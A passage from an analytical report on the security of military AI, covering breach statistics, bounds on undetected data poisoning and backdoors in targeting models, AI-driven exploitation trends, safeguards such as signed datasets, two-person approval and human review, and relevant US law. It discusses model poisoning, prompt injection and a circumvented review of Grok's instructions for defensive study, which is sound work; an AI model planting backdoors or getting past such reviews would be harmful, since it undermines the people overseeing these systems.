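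Heavy tails make trends hard to detect because one breach can greatly change a year's total. The security company Symantec reported that exposed records rose by 493 percent from 2012 to 2013. A later correction to the size of one breach, from 200 million records to 3.1 million, reduced that rise to 282 percent. When Edwards and his co-authors simulated breaches with no worsening trend, the total rose that much from one year to the next about 18 percent of the time.

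Using data up to September 2017, Wheatley and colleagues analyzed hacking separately from lost devices, accidental disclosure and insiders, and found that hacking breaches were becoming both more frequent and larger. Their median forecast for the second half of 2018 was 0.5 billion hacked items in the United States, with a 5 percent chance of more than 7 billion. The actual total was close to the median, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that their method works, because the forecast covered such a wide range.

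The later data suggest that hacking was getting worse, but most of the hacked items came from large web companies, and less than 1 percent came from government bodies. The trend may reflect the growth of companies with billions of accounts more than any change in the danger to a personnel agency.

### What the absence of known poisoning proves

Nobody has publicly confirmed data poisoning or a planted backdoor in a deployed targeting system. With no events, k/T (events divided by observation time) gives a rate of zero, which implies far more certainty than the record supports. A more sensible approach is to find the highest rate at which seeing no events would still be unsurprising.

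If each system has a chance p of being successfully attacked in a year, the chance of no successful attacks in n system-years is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, the chance of at least one successful attack would have been more than 95 percent.

Suppose armed forces have run 20 AI targeting systems for five years each, or 100 system-years in all. These numbers are invented because the real ones are secret. If no attacks were known, the upper bound would be 0.03 attacks per system per year, assuming that every attack would have become known. If only a share d of attacks would be detected and disclosed, the bound becomes 3/(nd), where n is the number of system-years. With d at 10 percent, it rises to 0.3 attacks per system per year, or six a year across all 20 systems. With d at 1 percent, it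 would be 60 a year across all 20, too high for the lack of known attacks to be reassuring.

The true value of d is unknown. Edwards and his co-authors cite surveys suggesting that between 60 and 89 percent of ordinary security incidents go unreported, but they note that the surveys were informal and nobody can confirm them. Poisoning probably becomes known even less often, because it can pass for ordinary error.

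The number of independent system-years may also be much smaller than it seems. If all 20 systems used the same commercial model, one poisoned training set could affect them all at once. Their record would then be closer to five years' experience with one system, and the bound would be 3/5, or three attacks every five years, even with perfect detection. The 2019 study describes a similar problem with ordinary breaches, because analysts can count a breach at a shared supplier as one event or as one event per customer. The problem has practical importance because the Pentagon depends on one supplier of language models inside classified systems.

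The upper bound shows only how large the risk could be. No attacks are known, but that would also be true if nobody had ever tried one. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often people attempt these attacks on real systems, which the poisoning experiments cannot measure.

### Which past cases are comparable

Past breaches are most useful for estimating the risk that someone will steal data from a targeting or surveillance system, because such systems store data on servers, give accounts to contractors and run commercial software, much as a personnel agency does. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's summary of its annual breach report, reports that 48 percent of breaches involved a third party. Third parties were also involved in the OPM theft, where hackers used a contractor's login, and in the FBI breach of February 2026.

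However, many of the breaches in the public statistics were accidents rather than deliberate compromises. Of the 2,253 breaches that Edwards and his co-authors studied, 1,412 came from negligence, such as losing a laptop or posting a file in the wrong place. A classified network may prevent many of these accidents but attract far more attention from foreign intelligence services. The first difference would lower the breach rate and the second would raise it, but there is no public figure for either.

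The number of exposed records is also a poor measure of harm in a targeting system. The British list of Afghan applicants named 18,714 people, too few to count as a large breach in the 2015 study. A stolen list of wiretapped numbers might be smaller still. Changing a single building's record could make a school look like a military base. Breach databases would probably not include that attack because they count exposed data, and so they offer no base rate for attacks on data integrity.

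Combining databases may increase the expected loss even if it reduces the number of breaches. The 2015 study found that a company with ten times the market value of another was about four times as likely to suffer a breach, and that its largest breaches were four to five times as large. If military databases followed this pattern, merging ten equal ones would cut the expected number of breaches by 60 percent but raise the expected number of records lost by about 80 percent. This is only a rough analogy, since databases have no market value and the effect on breach size levelled off among the largest companies. Still, it supports the researchers' suggestion that big organisations should consider decentralising their IT systems.

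Old cases also become less relevant as technology changes. A specialist in modelling cyber risk told Tech Monitor, a technology publication, that people in the field often consider data a decade or more old to be of little or no relevance. Excluding such data might make the record more representative of the present, but it would remove the OPM theft and leave only one event in the personnel calculation.

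Near misses can provide more evidence before further disasters happen. Wheatley and his co-authors compare cybersecurity with nuclear safety, where engineers estimate how close an incident came to being an accident. The 2011 tsunami hit both the Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini nuclear plants, but Daini happened to keep an external power line and avoided a complete blackout. Counting only accidents would leave out Daini's near miss. EchoLeak and the unlogged access in the Army's NGC2 prototype could also count as near misses. Someone would still have to judge how likely each was to lead to harm, but a public register of such cases would be a better basis for estimates than two thefts in twelve years.

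### Whether AI makes old rates too low

Most of the breaches behind these rates happened before AI could do much hacking. AI may now raise the rates by finding more software flaws or helping attackers exploit known ones faster, but it can also help defenders find and fix them.

Google's security researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). They also counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two thirds more than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports almost 100 percent growth in exploitation, presumably using a different comparison.

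Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to faster use of flaws that are already public, rather than to a surge in new secret ones. In one case, an AI agent working for a security company found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. One group of hackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. The growth in exploitation is well documented, but Google was more cautious about how attackers were using AI, saying only that it was "possible" they found it easier to exploit public flaws than to discover new ones.

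The security company VulnCheck found less cause for alarm in the first half of 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, even though disclosures rose sharply.

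Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, concluded that advanced AI had so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. The evidence supports this for the 1,061 reported flaws, but these would not include any that a foreign intelligence service found with AI and kept secret. Many of the reported flaws were also recent, so attackers may exploit more of them later.

Defenders benefit from finding a flaw only if they install the fix. Verizon's report found that 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier according to TechTarget, and that flaws had overtaken stolen passwords for the first time. That share could rise even if the number of breaches did not. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-found flaws. Slow repairs are a more likely explanation for the rise than AI-found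 flaws, since the median time to fix a flaw had grown from 32 to 43 days.

Statistics on attackers' use of AI are harder to turn into a breach rate. According to Palmer's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike reported that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. Some of these attackers would have struck without AI, and CrowdStrike sells protection against them. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research, released around a security conference in August, that found AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods.

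Fewer than 1 percent of the 793 malicious Claude users that Verizon and Anthropic analyzed were rated a high or critical risk, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that the median user sought help with 15 known hacking techniques. These figures describe ordinary criminals better than the attackers who matter most here, because a capable state could run its own models and never appear in a company's records.

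The cluster of break-ins at US agencies in 2026 is some evidence that the rate of breaches has risen, especially alongside Google's figures. But when Edwards and his co-authors simulated breaches at a constant underlying rate, the yearly number still jumped by 62 percent or more about one time in seven. Journalists may also have looked harder for such cases after the first few. Even if the rate did rise, the cluster cannot show how much of the increase came from AI.

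If AI had doubled the rate of large personnel breaches, the chance of at least one in the next year would rise from 15 to 28 percent, and over ten years from 81 to 96 percent. Both higher figures are well within the uncertainty of an estimate based on two breaches in twelve years. Over the next three years, the doubled rate would produce an average of one breach instead of half a breach, so it would take a long time to detect the change by counting breaches. Hundreds of software flaws are exploited each year, so a change in their rate should be detectable much sooner, but most of these flaws have nothing to do with military or intelligence systems.

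## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most of the public evidence on safeguards comes from breaches in which one was missing or failed. Such a case can show how a safeguard might have helped, but not how often it would help. Breach statistics don't show which protection would have stopped a theft, though they can suggest how likely a theft is.

The main official advice on protecting the data behind AI systems is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten practices. An agency can also use NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning to find attacks that its safeguards do not address. Encryption, for example, keeps data secret but does not protect against a false record that an authorised user enters.

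### Holding less data for less time

An agency can limit what a thief could copy by keeping less sensitive data. It can collect fewer details, set a date for deleting each kind, or use data masking, which replaces real names and numbers with realistic false ones before engineers train a model on the data. The NSA and its partners recommend data masking, and also advise erasing drives securely before reusing or discarding them.

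Deleting old files limits how much a thief can copy at once, but it protects less well against a thief who stays. Suppose an agency adds a million files a year. It holds 20 million at a time if it keeps each for 20 years and 5 million if it deletes each after five. Deletion would therefore cut what a thief could copy in one night by three quarters. Attackers were in OPM's network for nearly three years. Even with five-year deletion, a thief who stayed that long could take about 8 million files by copying the 5 million already there and each new one as it was added.

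The OPM theft also suggests that agencies could delete some records without losing much of use. Most of the stolen fingerprints were in archived records that nobody had analysed, and an agency is unlikely to often need records it has lost track of. An intelligence service risks losing more, because it cannot know whose calls will matter in five years. Deletion can also destroy evidence of a break-in, as when Vodafone Greece discarded the visitor books that might have shown who had entered its buildings.

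### Dividing stores and limiting access

If an agency divides its data among several databases with separate permissions, a stolen account gives access to less of it. Jack Teixeira's job was to keep classified computers running, and an account that let him do this without opening intelligence reports would have prevented most of his leaks. The Army's NGC2 prototype had no such limits, according to the 2025 memo. Some designs restrict software in the same way, for example by stopping a language model from using email while it reads untrusted text.

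The NSA guidance recommends a "zero trust" design, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside its own network. It also recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. Encryption would have protected the Pentagon's personnel files from intruders who took them without the key, but it would not have stopped the OPM hacker who used a contractor's login, because a system decrypts data for anyone logged in as an authorised user.

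Dividing data among separate systems brings back the problem Maven was meant to solve, which was that analysts spent nearly all their time gathering it. The guidance also advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If a model summarises nine public articles and one top secret intercept, the summary would be top secret, and a soldier with a lower clearance could not read it.

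Splitting a database also gives thieves more places to break into. If military databases followed the pattern that Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found among companies, splitting one into ten equal parts would make breaches two and a half times as common but cut the expected number of lost records by more than a third. This would suit an agency that fears one enormous loss, but it is less useful if a thief who steals two parts can rejoin them by matching names and birth dates.

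### Activity logs and two-person approval

Some people need broad access to do their jobs, and permissions alone cannot stop them from misusing it. A log of searches and changes lets someone else notice the misuse. The NSA found four of its 12 proven cases of deliberate misuse this way, one of them after four days. Logs also recorded Teixeira's hundreds of searches, but nobody acted on the records until investigators counted the searches after his arrest. Logs also need protection, since a spy who reads them can learn which places or people interest the analysts.

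Two-person approval can prevent an act rather than reveal it later. One person proposes a change, such as a new threshold for a target list, and the system applies it only after a second person agrees. If one employee in 1,000 were corrupt and pairs were chosen at random, both people would be corrupt in about one pair in a million. Real pairs are not random, because a junior employee may approve whatever a manager asks. The manager can also be the corrupt one, as when Peter Williams stole hacking tools from the unit he ran.

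xAI already had a review process when someone changed Grok's instructions, and the company said that person had circumvented it. This suggests that the software itself should refuse an unapproved change. Even then, the rule does not help if an organisation's leaders order both people to agree, which is the danger that Davidson and his co-authors fear most from heads of state.

The main drawback of requiring a second person's approval is delay, especially at night or in combat. An organisation can limit the delay by requiring approval only for rare and serious actions, such as copying a whole database. If every search needed approval, the approvers would probably stop reading the requests.

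### Control of suppliers

Hackers used a contractor's login at OPM and reached the FBI's surveillance records through a third party. A government cannot run its suppliers' security, but it can set security requirements that they must meet to sell to it. The Pentagon's main set of requirements is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a tiered scheme established in 2019. Its second phase would have introduced certification by outside assessors from November 10, 2026. On July 13, the Pentagon suspended that phase and kept self-assessment (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

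The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements partly because officials feared it would drive many companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) also attributes the decision to a shortage of assessors. The officials said they did not intend to weaken cybersecurity, and contractors must still follow the existing NIST standard.

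The cost argument has some merit for security too, because a military with fewer suppliers depends more on each one. But self-assessment relies on companies to find and admit their own faults. At Advana, outside auditors found that the access forms of 26 of 29 privileged users did not support their access, which the office could have discovered by reading its own files.

Software industry leaders also want "more mature vendors" to certify their own testing, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). The report compares this to the self-regulation that US aviation authorities allowed Boeing, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes. A security failure may be harder to notice than a plane crash, because a supplier may never learn that someone copied its code.

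Outside certification would still have missed some dangers. An assessor who checked a company's networks would probably have found nothing wrong with Williams, who was authorized to handle the tools. A supplier with excellent security could also deliver a model that someone had poisoned before the supplier obtained it. Backdoor scanners might catch some of these models, but they would also raise false alarms.

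### Signed records of data and models

Some public datasets use a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, to show whether a file has changed. A digital signature also ties the file to the holder of a secret key. The NSA and its partners advise owners to sign their original data and to have each person who revises it sign the new version. They also recommend a ledger that people can add to but not edit. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, engineers should abort the run and audit the entire database.

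Carlini and colleagues' experiment supports this advice, because comparing hashes would have exposed the 1,000 pictures they replaced in their own copy of a dataset. A signed ledger could also give investigators the reliable earlier copy they need to find altered records after a break-in. However, hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture. A permanent ledger also keeps old versions that the owner might prefer to delete. The guidance mentions this conflict but does not resolve it.

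A valid signature proves who approved a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. In Minab, the US military apparently relied on its own outdated map data. A signature would have confirmed that the data were authentic without revealing that the building was a school.

Web pages are even harder to check, because there is often no trusted original to compare them with. The guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This makes an attack harder, but a state that controlled a large network of sites could meet the test. The agencies call filtering such data "a best-effort endeavor". They want model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, but this would not cover poisoning that nobody has discovered.

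Later research has weakened the guidance's advice to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Five months after the guidance was published, the 250-document study found that the same number of corrupted documents worked in models trained on very different amounts of clean text. The guidance also suggests that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to mean an attack, and a gradual one ordinary drift, but a dormant backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

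### Confirming a target from an independent source

If a false record gets past all these protections, an analyst may still catch it by checking a source that does not depend on it, such as a recent photograph or another agency's files. American police officers do something similar when they confirm a record in the FBI's crime database with the force that entered it.

How much a second source helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each of two sources wrongly supports a strike on 10 percent of harmless buildings. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about roughly 1 percent of harmless buildings. If half of the first source's errors come from a database that the second also uses, the figure rises to about 5.5 percent. In a system that fuses data, a label on a drone image and a written summary may look like two sources even though a language model based the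 summary on the label. Records of where each item came from would help an analyst notice this.

An army can have a rule requiring corroboration and not follow it. Toh and Ayoub cite media investigations that found some Israeli analysts checked Lavender's recommendations against one piece of human intelligence instead of the customary two, while others accepted them without any corroboration. The Israeli military says its analysts verify the results. Getting a second source mostly takes time. A commander who waits for one may lose a moving target, but a building will still be there the next day. A single recent, independent source might have prevented the Minab strike.

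### When human review catches a corrupted output

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the system lacks or can examine the original evidence. Toh and Ayoub compare Maven's reported 60 percent accuracy in identifying tanks in good conditions with soldiers' 84 percent. They also describe SKYNET, a US program that analysed phone data from Pakistan and mistook a journalist for a member of al-Qaeda because of reporting trips to areas with known terrorist activity. The government put the journalist on a watch list. A reviewer who knew the person's profession would have had an innocent explanation for the travel.

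A reviewer who sees only a name and a score is unlikely to find such an error. Reviewers may also trust a machine's output over their own judgement because it seems more objective, a tendency called automation bias. Toh and Ayoub argue that combat worsens this bias because commanders have to act quickly on incomplete information.

The evidence for this in targeting is weaker than the argument. The 84 percent figure comes from a test of how well soldiers recognise tanks, which is a different task from correcting a machine's label. The accounts from Gaza describe real reviewers, but those officers had permission to adopt Lavender's results without looking at the underlying intelligence. Their behaviour could reflect deference to the machine, obedience to the army or a lack of time, and press interviews cannot separate these causes. An armed force could measure the effect in training by slipping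 known false targets among real ones and counting how many of them reviewers caught when working at different speeds. The planted errors would have to be as plausible as those a capable enemy might produce.

How quickly an army can review targets depends partly on how many reviewers it chooses to assign. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or just over three weeks for 100 analysts working eight-hour days. That would be feasible for a large army, though the delay would be serious in the first days of a war.

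US policy does not specify how much human review is required. A Pentagon directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Toh and Ayoub want the directive to set a minimum level of human oversight between identifying a target and firing, so that operators have a chance to correct mistakes.

### What US law requires

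Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has three provisions that are directly relevant to the security of military AI.

| Provision | What the Pentagon must do | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Adopt a department-wide AI security policy that covers model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks; review current practices and report to Congress | Policy by June 16, 2026; report by August 31, 2026 |
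| Section 1513 | Write a security framework for AI systems and require contractors to follow it; cover insiders, data poisoning, tampering and theft | Progress update by June 16, 2026; none for the framework |
| Section 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models and write standards for testing and security | Team by June 2026; standards by June 2027 |

The text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025), does not require the Pentagon to publish its policy or its report, so outsiders may not learn whether it met the deadlines or what gaps it found. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists principles for the ethical use of AI among the subjects of the section 1533 standards. The publication Lawfare doubts that those standards will emphasize safety as much as the law's wording suggests, because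 the Pentagon's priority is to accelerate AI. Lawfare sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

Section 1513 is the most relevant to suppliers. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, and the Pentagon must give priority to the most capable AI. But it must also weigh these benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. The law requires the Pentagon to build on existing schemes where feasible and names CMMC, whose second phase the Pentagon suspended seven months later. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that CMMC itself began with a provision in an earlier defence act and took years to come into effect. Contractors may wait just as long for binding rules on AI.

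Congress had still not finished the next act in the autumn of 2026. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). By mid-October the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could supply the record of near misses that risk estimates lack. The draft also included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

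### The dispute over commercial models

These laws are based on the assumption that the Pentagon will keep buying commercial AI and try to make it safer. *Mind the Gap*, an AI Now Institute paper by Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), questions that assumption. It argues that military AI and personal data may need to be insulated from commercial foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on very large datasets.

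The security argument against using commercial models in military systems rests on traceability, which means documenting everything that goes into a system during its development. Military systems require it so that engineers can establish that nobody has compromised any part. The makers of commercial models cannot fully provide it, because they train on web data of uncertain origin and rely on many workers to label examples and rate answers. Any of these sources could introduce a backdoor. An enemy can also study the public version of a model that an armed force has customised, and an attack that works on one model often works on others. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, also said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

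Khlaaf and colleagues separately propose removing personal data from the training of foundation models and limiting its transfer to third parties for intelligence purposes. Companies train models on information about private citizens, and attackers can recover some of the training data just by asking a model questions. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that a hostile state could use such data to pick out people to watch or attack. They acknowledge that their main examples of the harm, including Lavender, are not foundation models. A state that wanted Americans' personal data might also find it easier to buy them from a broker than to extract them from a model, so removing them from training would achieve little unless governments also restricted the brokers.

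The Pentagon argues for commercial AI mainly on grounds of speed. Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow" and wants the department on a wartime footing. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames excessive regulation for the West's loss of deterrence against China, though Palantir profits from faster buying. Companies have already built capable models, and the war in Iran gave the Pentagon an example of the speed it values.

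Updating models quickly can sometimes improve security. Some newer models resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors, so an armed force that takes years to approve an update might be using a more vulnerable model. A military laboratory with less money and experience might also build a model that is easier to fool.

Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still make errors and could leak training data through their answers. Language models also need a great deal of text. In the 250-document study, even a model with 13 billion parameters was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than a person could read in a thousand years without a break. A military language model trained on that much text would probably need the web too, and would then have much of the same poisoning risk. Separation is more practical for the models that recognise vehicles, which can learn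 from far smaller sets of labelled images. The US mapping and imagery agency already makes some of these for Maven.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI in defence, whoever built it, should meet the kinds of risk threshold that engineers set for other dangerous systems. One common scale has four levels, and the lowest allows a safety function to fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed. A vision model that misidentified 40 percent of tanks would not meet even that level on its own. The scale is less suited to deliberate attacks, because an enemy can keep looking for inputs that make a model fail.

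Toh and Ayoub propose that Congress set up a commission to study the risks of mixing commercial and military uses of foundation models, and whether military-only models would reduce those risks. To find out whether they would, the commission would need to compare military-only models with commercial ones on the same military tasks and under the same attacks. It would also need access to results that the Pentagon and its suppliers do not currently share.
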